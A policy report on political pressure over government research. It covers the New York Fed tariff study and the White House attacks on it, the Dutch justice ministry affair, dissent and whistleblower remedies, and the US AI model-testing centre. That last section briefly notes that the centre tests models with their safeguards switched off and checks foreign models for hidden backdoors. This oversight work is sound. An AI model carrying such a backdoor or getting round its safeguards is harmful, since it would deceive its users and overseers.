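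Suppose a foreign firm sells a product for $100 and the United States puts a 10 percent tariff on it. If the firm keeps its price at $100, the importer pays $110 and bears the whole tariff. Amiti and colleagues found that from January to August 2025 a tariff of that size lowered exporters' prices by only about 0.6 percent, to $99.40 in this example. The importer then pays $109.34, including $9.94 in duty. The importer's extra $9.34 equals 94 percent of the duty, and the exporter bears the other 6 percent. The importer's share fell to 92 percent in September and October and to 86 percent in November, when the price cut reached 1.4 percent.

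The paper estimated these price cuts from Census Bureau trade records. It approximated the price of each narrowly defined product from each country by dividing the value of a month's imports, before duty, by the quantity. For every month from January 2024 to November 2025, it calculated how much the price and the tariff had changed over the previous twelve months. A regression then tested whether prices fell more where tariffs rose more, allowing for each product's usual price trend and for anything that moved all of one country's prices in a given month, such as a change in its currency. An earlier study used this approach on the tariffs of Trump's first term and found that exporters did not cut their prices at all.

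The regression would detect a price cut that Vietnamese exporters made on taxed goods but not on exempt ones. If they cut every price, perhaps because the tariffs had weakened Vietnam's currency, the regression would count the cut as a national trend and attribute none of it to the tariff. The dollar fell in 2025, so a large cut of this kind is unlikely, but the study can't rule it out.

The rough prices can also mislead. If importers switch to cheaper versions of a product, the average price falls even if no exporter has cut its prices. Importers may also under-report what they paid to save duty. In 2021 economists at the New York Fed attributed much of the recorded fall in the trade deficit with China to tariff evasion, which they estimated had cost $10 billion in revenue in 2020. Both problems would make exporters seem to pay more of the tariff than they do, so correcting them would make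 the result worse for the White House.

The study also measures effects only at the border, so it doesn't show how American importers split the cost with their customers, whether any factories moved to the United States, or what happened to wages. And Americans don't lose all the money they pay in tariffs, since the Treasury collects it.

Treasury & Risk (2026) reports that Gita Gopinath of Harvard and Brent Neiman of Chicago also found that almost all of the tariffs passed into American import prices. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that foreign exporters bear 5 percent of the cost, and Germany's Kiel Institute estimated 4 percent. The Kiel researchers found that Indian exporters mostly kept their prices unchanged and shipped less.

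### Hassett's technical objections

Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said on CNBC on 18 February that the study was the worst paper he had seen in the history of the Federal Reserve system and that its analysis "wouldn't be accepted in a first-semester econ class".

Hassett mainly complained that the paper looked at prices and ignored quantities. Buchwald, in *Kevin Hassett says Fed researchers should be 'disciplined'*, replied for CNN that it did consider import volumes, because it calculated average duty rates from the value of imports. The paper does consider volumes when it describes how tariffs rose and trade shifted, but it estimates who pays from prices alone, so Hassett was partly right. His stronger claim, that the paper assumes "quantities don't move at all" (quoted in Raw Story's *Trump adviser demands Fed economists be 'disciplined' for arguing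 with presidential tactic*), is wrong, because the prices in the records are those that importers paid after they had cut orders or changed suppliers.

Hassett also argued that tariffs would bring production home, raising demand for American workers and so their wages. This could be true even if Americans paid the full cost of the tariffs, because who pays is a separate question. The study was open to this objection because it used the phrase "economic burden", which a casual reader could take as a verdict on the whole policy. A full verdict would have to count any gain in wages, but also the higher prices that American producers can charge once imports cost more. The CBO expects those increases to be large enough that consumer prices rise by the full 95 percent of the tariff cost that Americans bear, according to Fox Business' *Kevin Hassett says Fed economists should be 'disciplined' over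 tariff study*. Trade records give limited support to the idea that production is coming home, since China's share of American imports fell below 10 percent but Mexico and Vietnam gained the most market share.

Hassett's weakest argument was about real wages, meaning pay adjusted for inflation. He said they rose by $1,400 on average in 2025, and that consumers couldn't have gained if the study were correct. But his figure doesn't separate the effect of tariffs from other causes. Real wages would also have risen by $1,400 if tariffs had cost each worker $600 and other causes had raised real wages by $2,000.

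White House spokesman Kush Desai also complained, in the Washington Examiner's *Kevin Hassett faces blowback* (2026), that the research was "designed for news headlines rather than peer review". Because the post carried a disclaimer, the government's peer review rules would not have required a review even if they covered the bank. Still, it is reasonable to want outside review of a result that attracts this much attention. New York Fed president John Williams answered that the work built on research that journals had already vetted. Michael Strain of the conservative American Enterprise Institute told Axios' *Trump's economic adviser says authors of tariff study should be "disciplined"* that the findings fit both standard economics and related papers.

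### The call for discipline

Hassett also said that the people behind the paper should "presumably be disciplined". Even if all his technical points had been correct, the usual remedy would have been a critical reply, a corrected estimate or a better study. President Trump's own order on research standards defines scientific misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and excludes "honest error or differences of opinion". Hassett alleged bad economics and partisanship, neither of which meets that definition.

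The White House has no direct power to discipline the New York Fed's researchers. The New York Fed has its own board of directors, which appoints its president with the approval of the Fed's governors. But the remark came six months after Trump had dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics over a jobs report and told the chief executive of Goldman Sachs to find a new economist after Goldman's researchers predicted that consumers would pay most of the tariffs. Researchers elsewhere in government, who have less protection, could conclude that unwelcome findings might put their jobs at risk.

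Pierre Yared, then acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, defended Hassett the next day, saying that criticising a study "is not an attack on Fed independence" and that the reaction was a little hyperbolic (Bloomberg, *White House Adviser Yared Defends Hassett Criticism of Fed Study*, 2026). Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, called the criticism "another step to try to compromise the Fed's independence" and said the dispute was "really about monetary policy" (Bloomberg, *Kashkari Rips Hassett Criticism of NY Fed Tariff Analysis*, 2026).

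Yared is right about criticism, and Kashkari would have had little to complain about if Hassett had only criticised. But Yared's defence leaves out Hassett's call for punishment, which is what threatens independence. Kashkari's claim about motive is plausible, since the administration was pressing for lower interest rates while the Justice Department investigated the Fed's chair, but Hassett's remarks don't prove it. The remarks are objectionable whether he was thinking about interest rates or only about tariffs.

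Hassett soon withdrew his call for discipline. On 24 February, nine Democratic senators wrote to ask him whether Fed staff should ever be disciplined for their analyses. Their letter (Office of Senator Alsobrooks, 2026) cites a 20 February article that reported the withdrawal. *New York Fed president defends controversial tariff research* (Fitzgerald, 2026) also reports it, and quotes Williams as saying of disagreement with the research, "That's normal."

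A later New York Fed staff report, *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices*, covered the step that the February post had left out. It found that tariffs raise the prices of imported goods quickly, while their effects on goods made in America take nine to twelve months to work through supply chains. In October, Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026), who had written the February post with a fourth author, traced the effect of tariffs from the border to shop prices in *How Fast Do Tariffs Pass Through into Consumer Prices?* Two days later, *Tariffs added 2.9 percentage points to goods inflation, New York Fed finds* (Almazora 2026) reported the bank's estimate.

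### The 2025 order's charges against earlier work

Trump's order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* assigns an appointee to judge whether staff have broken its rules, and it justifies those rules with complaints about earlier administrations. Three of those complaints are specific enough to check.

The first concerns the CDC's COVID-19 guidance on reopening schools. According to the White House, the guidance "incorporated edits by the American Federation of Teachers", discouraged in-person lessons and kept many schools partly closed. Emails that a conservative watchdog group obtained in 2021 confirm that the CDC adopted two of the union's suggestions almost word for word. One covered alternative duties for teachers at high risk from the virus, and the other said that a new variant might require an update to the guidance. The CDC replied that it routinely consults the groups its guidance affects.

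Both suggestions concern policy and change no scientific finding. The more burdensome parts of the guidance were the six feet of distance between pupils, which the CDC cut to three a month later, and the advice to limit attendance where the virus was spreading fast, which was then most of the country. Critics had good evidence against these, since the CDC's own researchers had written in January 2021 that schools taking precautions seemed to add little to the spread of the virus. But the emails don't show that the union wrote those passages, and many of the closed schools had been closed since 2020. The claim that children were unlikely to pass on the virus was also better supported for young children than for teenagers. So the charge of outside influence holds, but the harm that the order attributes to the guidance is much harder to establish.

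The charge about right whales is the strongest. In 2021 the National Marine Fisheries Service had to judge whether entanglement in fishing gear threatened the species' survival. It relied on a pessimistic projection because it believed Congress wanted endangered animals to get the benefit of the doubt. In June 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the Endangered Species Act does not give them that benefit. The Act requires the agency to use the best available data and determine what is likely, so the agency could not deliberately choose the worst case.

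The lobster industry was right, although it had an obvious interest in winning. The agency had misread a law, but it had been open about its assumption, so it had not falsified anything. How much caution to apply is a policy choice, which Congress had already made in this case.

The third charge concerns RCP 8.5, one of four standard scenarios that climate researchers adopted around 2011. The number is the extra energy that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The order calls the scenario a worst case with "highly unlikely" assumptions, including more coal burning than the world's recoverable reserves would allow. Published research supports much of this. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that such scenarios assume an implausible return to coal, and Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* in 2020 that it was misleading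 to present RCP 8.5 as business as usual. Other researchers replied that year that the scenario still closely matched total emissions to date and remained useful for planning to mid-century.

The order's criticism of agencies is weaker. It says they used RCP 8.5 to assess a "higher" warming scenario, which is an accurate label. It then says that presenting the scenario as likely is misleading, but it doesn't name an agency that did so. One of the most prominent uses of RCP 8.5 was in the National Climate Assessment of 2017 and 2018, which the government published during Trump's first term, a period the order's review of past work leaves out.

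### The Dutch justice ministry's research centre

Hassett's complaints and those in the order were public, but officials at the Dutch justice ministry made theirs in private. The ministry has its own research centre, known by its Dutch initials WODC, which studies crime and justice and commissions work from universities. In December 2017 the television programme *Nieuwsuur* used internal emails to report that ministry officials had pressed the centre to make drug policy studies fit the minister's firm position on cannabis and the coffee shops allowed to sell it. A researcher at the centre had already complained inside the ministry.

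The justice minister at the time of the broadcast, Ferdinand Grapperhaus, commissioned several outside inquiries. They found that officials had improperly influenced studies, including how they framed their questions and worded their conclusions, and that the centre had too little protection from the ministry. The officials, whom nobody accused of inventing data, had worked through comments on drafts, which are hard to tell from a client's ordinary requests for a clear report.

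Dutch researchers had a standard for this from 2005, when the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences published a model declaration for commissioned research. It allows a client to choose the subject, but researchers must not design the work to produce the result the client wants. The declaration depended on researchers being able to refuse a client, and the ministry's officials were both their clients and their colleagues.

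After the inquiries, the ministry wrote the centre's independence into formal rules. Policy officials can still suggest subjects and contribute what they know, but the centre chooses its methods, decides its conclusions and publishes its reports within a set period. It also has offices outside the ministry's headquarters. Readers can now assume that the minister did not choose the publication date, which matters as much for uncontroversial reports as for controversial ones.

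### Five tests

The following tests are this report's own, drawn from the three cases and from the standards agencies already use. No agency has adopted them as a set.

1. Did the objector rely on a standard that existed before the result?
2. Does the objector apply that standard whichever way results point?
3. Are competent people, without a stake in the result, judging the objection?
4. Are the reasons in writing, under someone's name?
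5. Is the remedy correction or punishment?

These tests are based on an objector's behavior rather than motive. Behavior is easier to observe, and outsiders can rarely establish a motive. A self-interested objection can also be correct, as the lobster industry's was.

| Test | Hassett on the tariff study | The 2025 order's charges | Dutch officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior standard | None cited beyond a first-semester class | Yes for whales, partly for schools and climate | None known |
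| Applied both ways | No | No, the review covers only the Biden years | Reported pressure favoured the minister's line |
| Competent, neutral judges | An economist, but the President's adviser | A court for whales, an appointee for later cases | No, until the inquiries |
| Written reasons | No, an interview | Yes, in a signed order | Only in private emails |
| Remedy | Punishment, later withdrawn | Correction, with possible discipline | Changes to the text |

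Hassett fails the second test because he demanded that the New York Fed account for everything a tariff might change, then cited a one-year rise in wages without accounting for other causes. The New York Fed paper does better. It used the approach that had found no price cuts by exporters in 2018 and 2019. The 2025 data showed the foreign share rising to 14 percent, which suited the White House, and the paper reported this as one of its two main results.

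The tests are less decisive in other cases. A fault may come to light only after the result, so failing the first test does not make an objection political. When the appointee in the roads ministry asked about the new motorway, no rule had mentioned motorways, and her question improved the estimate. In such cases, written reasons and neutral judges matter more than a standard that nobody could have written in time.

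The first test is inconclusive for RCP 8.5 because the right standard depends on the purpose. An engineer designing a dam wants to know about an unlikely flood, while a ministry forecasting average crop yields does not want its central estimate to depend on one. Researchers who disagree about the scenario often have different uses in mind, and a general rule against unlikely assumptions would set the same standard for all of those uses.

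In the Dutch case, changes to conclusions are easier to judge than changes to research questions. A ministry may ask only whether licensed cannabis growing would break a treaty, and not whether it would reduce crime. If the report states that question, readers can see what it leaves out. But the published report would look the same if an official had changed the question after an early draft pointed to an unwelcome conclusion. People cannot apply the tests to objections they never see, and the public learned of the Dutch objections only because someone showed the emails to journalists.

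A written standard can also be biased. The EPA's rule against studies with private data seemed even-handed because it applied to every study, but it most affected research that supports limits on pollution. Before adopting a standard, an agency can check for this kind of bias by identifying which existing studies the standard would exclude.

Selective scrutiny is the hardest problem because every objection can be correct. Suppose an agency has 40 studies of a policy. Twenty support the government's position and 20 do not, and 4 in each group have serious errors. An appointee asks reviewers to check only the 20 unwelcome studies. They find the 4 bad ones, explain the errors in writing and have those studies withdrawn. Legislators now see 20 studies in favour and 16 against, although the sound studies are split 16 to 16. Each withdrawal would pass four of the tests. The second test would reveal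 the problem only if someone compared the studies the appointee sent for review with those she left alone, so an agency needs to publish a list of both or choose studies for checking at random.

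## What research staff can do when they are overruled

If a researcher concludes that an appointee's objection to her study was political but that the agency will follow the appointee anyway, she can record her dissent, publish under her own name with a disclaimer, take her name off the agency's version, file an integrity complaint, disclose the matter as a whistleblower, go to the legislature or resign. Each step is usually harder on her than the one before. The milder ones leave the decision with her managers. The stronger ones bring in outsiders but protect her only under certain conditions.

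### Recording a dissent

The mildest remedy is a written objection that stays on file with the decision. If the roads ministry shelves the speed-limit study because it considers the compared roads poorly matched, the staff can defend the match in a memo that a later minister or auditor can read. Managers can easily ignore a memo, so some agencies require a reply. The US State Department's Dissent Channel lets diplomats write directly to the Secretary of State's policy staff, who usually reply within 60 days. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 study by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that diplomats have mostly used the channel five to ten times a year and that the reply often just restates existing policy.

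The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, goes further and has specialists investigate the disagreement. It created its differing professional opinion programme in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. Almost any employee or contractor can file an opinion, except the commissioners and holders of certain confidential or policy-making posts. The disputed position must already be official, because staff challenge drafts through a separate "non-concurrence" process. The NRC (2023) set out the procedure in a directive:

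1. The employee normally talks to her managers first. She then files a form that explains the agency's position, her own view and what could happen if the agency rejects it. She can also name specialists she would like on the panel.
2. The programme manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement check that the case qualifies. They may try to settle it informally.
3. They set up a panel, normally of three people, with the employee and the official who will decide. One member should come from her list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, normally from another office, and no member should have authority over her.
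4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her, investigates and writes a report. Her qualifications and possible motives should play no part in the review.
5. The head of the office that issued the disputed document normally decides, and must give reasons. The panel's report does not bind him.
6. She can appeal within 15 business days, usually to the executive director for operations, a senior career official whose decision is final. Contractors cannot appeal.

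A researcher who is overruled can hide her identity from everyone except a manager who files on her behalf. When the case closes, she can ask the agency to publish the file, with or without her name, but managers decide what to release. She must carry out any work that follows from the decision, even if she still disagrees.

The main weakness is that the head of an office judges a complaint about his own office. Publication partly makes up for this, since readers can see whether he overruled the panel. In a 2017 case described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, the panel reported on 5 June, the director decided on 28 June, and the agency published the opinions, the report and the decision on 21 July. But managers can keep a dissent private. When a staff member objected to a proposed change in how the agency screens inspection findings, the NRC mentioned the objection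 in a paper to its commissioners and put the text in a non-public enclosure, so outsiders can learn that somebody objected but not why.

### What the programme has achieved

Panels have sided with some staff who thought the agency was too lax and others who thought it was too strict. One panel upheld a complaint that the agency had improperly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia plant. Another, described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*, sided with a staff member who objected to five violations that inspectors had recorded at the Cooper plant in Nebraska, concluding that the agency lacked justification for them.

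Nobody has measured how often the programme improves a decision. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, collected more than 400 concerns about the two dissent processes, but the agency's tracking data could confirm only the complaints about slowness. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep both processes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal answer. Staff filed just over three differing professional opinions a year from 2010 to 2018, according to POGO, and most cases from 2005 to 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120.

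Many staff who file objections believe they are penalized for it. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported that three quarters of those surveyed had poor performance reviews after objecting, and only 32 percent thought the agency had fully considered their views. The agency's inspector general confirmed that some ratings had fallen but could not show that the objections were the cause. POGO also cites a survey in which every respondent reported some negative consequence. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, notes that this figure could come from a single reply, but he thinks the fear is real and widespread.

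Surveys of the whole staff are firmer evidence. In 2015, about 15 percent of respondents said they would not use either dissent process, and 82 percent of those (about 12 percent of all respondents) gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. The NRC's own study of reprisal, released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found only about five reports in three years. It suggested that staff may not complain because the complaint can end up with the managers they are complaining about.

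In March 2026 the agency cut its target for resolving a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, and began ranking dissents by their importance to safety. Congress had asked in 2024 that delays be proportionate to safety significance. Mike King, the agency's executive director, told Nuclear News that he did not want to spend years on unimportant issues (*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026).

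A dissent that takes a year to resolve does little good, even for the person who filed it, and the old rules gave the panel 75 business days for its report alone. But the agency tested the faster timetable on two non-concurrences, so the trials did not show that a panel can settle a difficult dispute about an established position in 21 days. The ranking also gives more resources to issues that seem important, so whoever does the ranking influences how carefully the agency examines a dissent.

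### Publishing alone or withdrawing a name

If an agency rejects a researcher's analysis, she may still be able to publish it as her own. US ethics rules let a federal employee use her official title on an article in a scientific journal if a disclaimer makes clear that the views are hers. This helps when an appointee does not want the agency to endorse a result. It helps little when the appointee wants nobody to see the result, because the agency can refuse clearance for work she did on the job, and she may not use its unpublished data without permission. The roads researcher could publish a general article about matching roads, but not the crash counts.

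An overruled researcher can also remove her name from the agency's report. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, says every author must approve the final version, so an author who rejects an edited conclusion has good grounds to withdraw her name. Doing so carries little risk for her, but it tells readers little, because many agency reports list no authors and few readers will notice a missing name. If she wants readers to know she objected, she has to explain her withdrawal publicly, and the US Constitution gives her less protection for that than she might expect.

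### *Garcetti v. Ceballos*

In 2000 Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo recommending that his office drop a case because a sheriff's deputy had seriously misrepresented facts to get a search warrant. His superiors went ahead with the case, and he claimed that they then moved him to a worse job and denied him a promotion. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4 in 2006.

Before Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006), courts asked whether a public employee had spoken as a citizen on a matter of public concern. If so, they weighed her interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its offices. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion in Garcetti held that an employee who speaks as part of her official duties is not speaking as a citizen, so courts do not weigh those interests. He reasoned that the government had in effect commissioned the speech and could control it,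 and that judges would otherwise have to supervise everyday disagreements between public employees and their managers.

The rule is especially hard on researchers because writing down findings is their job. A government economist who estimates tariff costs has no First Amendment claim if her agency punishes her for the estimate. If she writes to a newspaper about school funding, a court would weigh her interests against the agency's. She therefore has the least constitutional protection on the subject she knows best. A letter about tariffs that she writes at home is harder to classify, because courts look at her actual duties.

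In Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Justice Souter worried in dissent about professors at public universities. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion left open whether the rule covers "scholarship or teaching", and several appeals courts have since declined to apply it to professors. An agency scientist could argue that her papers are also scholarship, but her claim is weaker because her employer decides what it publishes. Kennedy pointed employees towards whistleblower laws for protection instead.

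### Integrity complaints and whistleblower law

Staff can file an integrity complaint, and the agency then decides whether somebody broke its research rules. A complaint can lead to a correction, but the agency controls the procedure, and under the 2025 order on research standards a senior appointee runs it. After the Hurricane Dorian complaints, NOAA asked an outside body, the National Academy of Public Administration, to investigate. The academy's panel found that NOAA's acting head had broken the agency's rules, but he kept his job.

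Whistleblower law can protect a researcher who takes the matter elsewhere. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 defines censorship as any effort to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress" research, analysis or technical information. Disclosing censorship is not automatically protected, though. The employee must reasonably believe that the censorship is causing, or will cause, one of these results:

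- a violation of a law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement or a gross waste of funds
- an abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

Suppose an American appointee deletes a researcher's finding that a lower speed limit would prevent 1,500 injury crashes a year. If she reveals the deletion, she can point to a specific danger. If he deletes her estimate of who pays a tariff, nobody's safety is at stake, so she would have to argue that he abused his authority or broke a rule. Thinking he chose the wrong speed limit does not by itself make her a whistleblower, because the law does not cover disagreement with a lawful policy choice.

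The 2012 Act also covers disclosures employees make in the normal course of their duties, which fills part of the gap that *Garcetti* left. Public disclosure loses protection if a statute specifically forbids it or the information is classified, but the employee can still take classified evidence to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation does not count as a statute, so an agency cannot remove this protection by writing a secrecy rule.

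If an agency punishes a researcher for a disclosure, she has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. This legal test strongly favours the employee, but PEER's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* (2021), a handbook for public employees, warns that the laws have significant loopholes and that the agencies enforcing them sometimes lack the staff or the will. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears most of these cases, and the President can now probably dismiss its members at will. Staff in Schedule Policy/Career must complain inside their own agency.

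Surveys by the same board suggest that retaliation is hard to prevent by law. MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle* reports that in both 1992 and 2010, about a third of employees who felt their agency had identified them as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisal.

### Going to the legislature and resigning

A 1912 law prohibits interference with federal employees' right to give information to Congress. Congress can demand drafts, question appointees under oath and withhold money, which no internal panel can do. But the committee chairs who control hearings belong to the majority party, so a scientist whose findings embarrass a president of that party may find no chair willing to hold a hearing.

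A scientist can get a hearing and still lose their post. Rick Bright ran the US agency that funds vaccine development until officials moved him to another job in April 2020. He said this was because he had resisted the wide use of hydroxychloroquine, an unproven COVID-19 treatment. He filed a whistleblower complaint, testified to a House subcommittee in May and resigned in October. The government settled with him in 2021.

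Resigning frees a researcher to speak as a private citizen, although she must still keep classified information secret. Susan Wood, who led women's health at the Food and Drug Administration, resigned in August 2005 over the agency's delay in approving an emergency contraceptive for sale without a prescription, which its scientific staff had supported. The agency approved sales to adults a year later. Her resignation drew attention to the delay, but two senators were also blocking the confirmation of the agency's head until it made a decision on the drug. A researcher can protest this way only once, and the agency can replace her with somebody more compliant.

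### David Nutt and the British principles

Critics may say that a researcher who speaks publicly is campaigning, as a British home secretary said of David Nutt in 2009. Nutt, a professor at Imperial College London, was an outside adviser rather than a member of staff. He was the unpaid chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises ministers on how to classify drugs. The council had advised keeping cannabis in class C, the lowest of three legal classes, but the government moved it to class B. In a lecture that a research centre published in October 2009, Nutt argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and criticised how ministers had treated the evidence.

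Alan Johnson, the home secretary, dismissed Nutt, saying he could not be both a government adviser and "a campaigner against government policy". Several members of the council resigned in protest.

Johnson's objection fits some of Nutt's statements better than others. Nutt's ranking of harms was a finding, though it depended on how he weighted different harms. Advisers need to be able to publish such rankings to be useful. The council's view that cannabis belonged in class C was advice, which ministers could reject because they also had to consider policing and public attitudes. Nutt's criticism of how ministers treated evidence came closest to campaigning, but he was describing the use of his own field's research. If a minister misstates a finding, the person who produced it should be able to correct the error.

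The government's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*, published in March 2010, say that advisers should be free from political interference and free to publish their research. Advisers may also communicate their advice publicly when it conflicts with government policy, subject to normal confidentiality, but must make clear in what capacity they are speaking. They should respect ministers' democratic mandate to weigh other considerations, and ministers should explain publicly when they reject advice. Under these rules Johnson could not properly have dismissed Nutt for the ranking or for repeating the council's advice. He might still have relied on a clause that forbids both sides to undermine "mutual trust", a phrase loose enough to cover sharp criticism.

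The principles protect independent advisers, but permanent staff work under the civil service code and their departments' publication rules. A government researcher can state a finding in a published report and argue for a policy inside the department, but she cannot campaign publicly against the minister's choice. She also has much more to lose than Nutt did. He kept his university post, founded a rival committee on drugs and published a new ranking of drug harms in *The Lancet* in 2010 that put alcohol above heroin. A career toxicologist who lost her job would lose her salary and her access to the data.

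### Limits of the remedies

Many of these remedies depend on officials close to the dispute. At the State Department, the inspector general confirmed in 2019 that an appointee who had overseen the Dissent Channel removed a career employee from her job for political reasons. In the Dutch cannabis affair, a researcher complained internally, but the outside inquiries began only after journalists obtained the emails. POGO wants agencies to let staff dissent anonymously, allow appeals, and publish how often staff use the channels and whether they report retaliation. Many of these proposals follow the NRC's example (POGO's *New Report Finds Policy Dissent Channels for Federal Workers Fall Short*).

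A researcher on a short contract may also run out of time. The NRC's old targets allowed 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, about ten months in all, which is more than 40 percent of a two-year contract. The manager who decides whether to renew her contract may be the one whose position she is challenging.

Confidentiality duties are especially restrictive for researchers who test companies' products. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal business secrets without authorisation. Because the Act is a statute, it may remove whistleblower protection from a public disclosure, which an agency rule cannot do. A researcher can still go to an inspector general, but other specialists cannot check her claim without seeing the evidence.

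Specialists with well-paid alternatives may leave instead of contesting a decision. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who can easily leave an organisation have less reason to stay and complain. A toxicologist who can do her work only in government has more reason to object than a software engineer who can double her salary by leaving. Among departing NRC staff who answered an exit survey between 2014 and early 2017, 7 percent named fear of reprisal as a factor in their decision to leave.

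Hirschman also thought that a credible threat to leave makes managers listen. An office head who needs an engineer to finish a test may well give way if she threatens to leave, but an appointee who would be glad to see her go will not.

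## The US centre for testing AI models, 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models relies on specialists who could easily find work elsewhere. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make models do what their developers intend. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. But the centre is small and has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests.

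Since 2025 the Trump administration has rewritten the centre's mission, forced out one director, lost another, and given an intelligence agency the leading role in testing models for hacking ability. According to unnamed officials cited in news reports, the White House also told the centre to stop publishing reports on models and later asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

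### What the centre does and whom it can compel

The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and put it inside NIST, which develops measurement methods and standards but does not regulate companies. Elizabeth Kelly became the first director in February 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. The centre's head answers to NIST's director, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, now Howard Lutnick.

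NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the centre's tasks. Staff write voluntary guidelines for securing AI systems. They test American and foreign models, mainly for abilities that could help someone attack computers or make biological or chemical weapons. They also check models from rival countries for backdoors, which are concealed ways to make a system misbehave. The page gives the centre the lead only on unclassified evaluations.

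Testing American models depends on voluntary agreements. A company gives the centre access to a model, often before release. Staff test it, sometimes with its safeguards switched off to see what it could do if someone got round them, and report their findings to the company. The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, covered major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers. In 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the earlier partners had renegotiated their agreements to fit Lutnick's directives.

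Companies and officials can both ignore the test results. A company can also release a model before testing ends or refuse to sign an agreement at all. The Commerce Department's compulsory powers belong to other offices. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

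The centre seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic switched it off, and Chris Fall, the centre's director at the time, was among those who knew what it could do. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence. It attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the investor David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser. Appointees may weigh a test result against other considerations, just as the roads minister may keep her 60 limit. But the public has no report of these tests to compare with the decision, whereas the minister's voters can read the crash study.

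Transformer also notes that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their recent models list several weaknesses found by the UK AI Security Institute and none found by the American centre. The American staff may have found less, or they may report to companies privately, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of their work.

### Reconciling the budget figures

The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, while Transformer gives about $15 million. The lower figure is the amount Congress appropriates each year. The higher figure also includes $5 million a year from a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to update their technology.

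The two outlets' comparisons with Britain also give similar figures for the British institute's budget. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which implies roughly $80 million for the institute. Transformer says the institute has almost six times the centre's $15 million, or a little under $90 million.

The appropriation is $10 million, the same as the wiki's figure for the centre's first budget in 2024. Inflation has since reduced its value, and the centre's work has grown. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The loan would pay for 20 more, but only for two years. A bill in the House would raise the total to $20 million.

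### A new mission and three heads in four months

The table places the main events at the stage of research they affect and gives the evidence for each.

| Date | Event | Stage affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | New name (CAISI) and new mission | Question | Commerce Department announcement |
| April 2026 | Director Collin Burns leaves within days | All, through the leadership | Departure well documented, reasons less so |
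| May 2026 | Announcement of testing agreements disappears | Release | Visible on the website, but unnamed sources say who ordered it |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Method and use | Published order |
| June 2026 | Instruction to stop publishing model assessments | Release | Unnamed sources |
| July 2026 | Director Chris Fall resigns | All, through the leadership | Commerce Department confirmation |
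| August 2026 | Members of Congress ask questions | None directly | A public letter on model access and a press report on the halted assessments |
| By October 2026 | New name (CAISSI) | None | Official documents |
| November 2026 | Report of an informal line to the White House | Potentially all | Two unnamed former officials |

The Commerce Department made a political argument when it announced the 2025 renaming. It complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits (quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*). By March 2026 the centre's focus areas, according to NIST (2026), were the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, and the security of American systems.

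These choices concern which questions the centre studies, where an elected government has its strongest claim to decide. But two parts of the mission could affect what the tests find. The centre must concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which gives staff less reason to look for a danger nobody has yet demonstrated. It must also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Evidence that American models are dangerous would help the foreign regulators the centre is supposed to resist.

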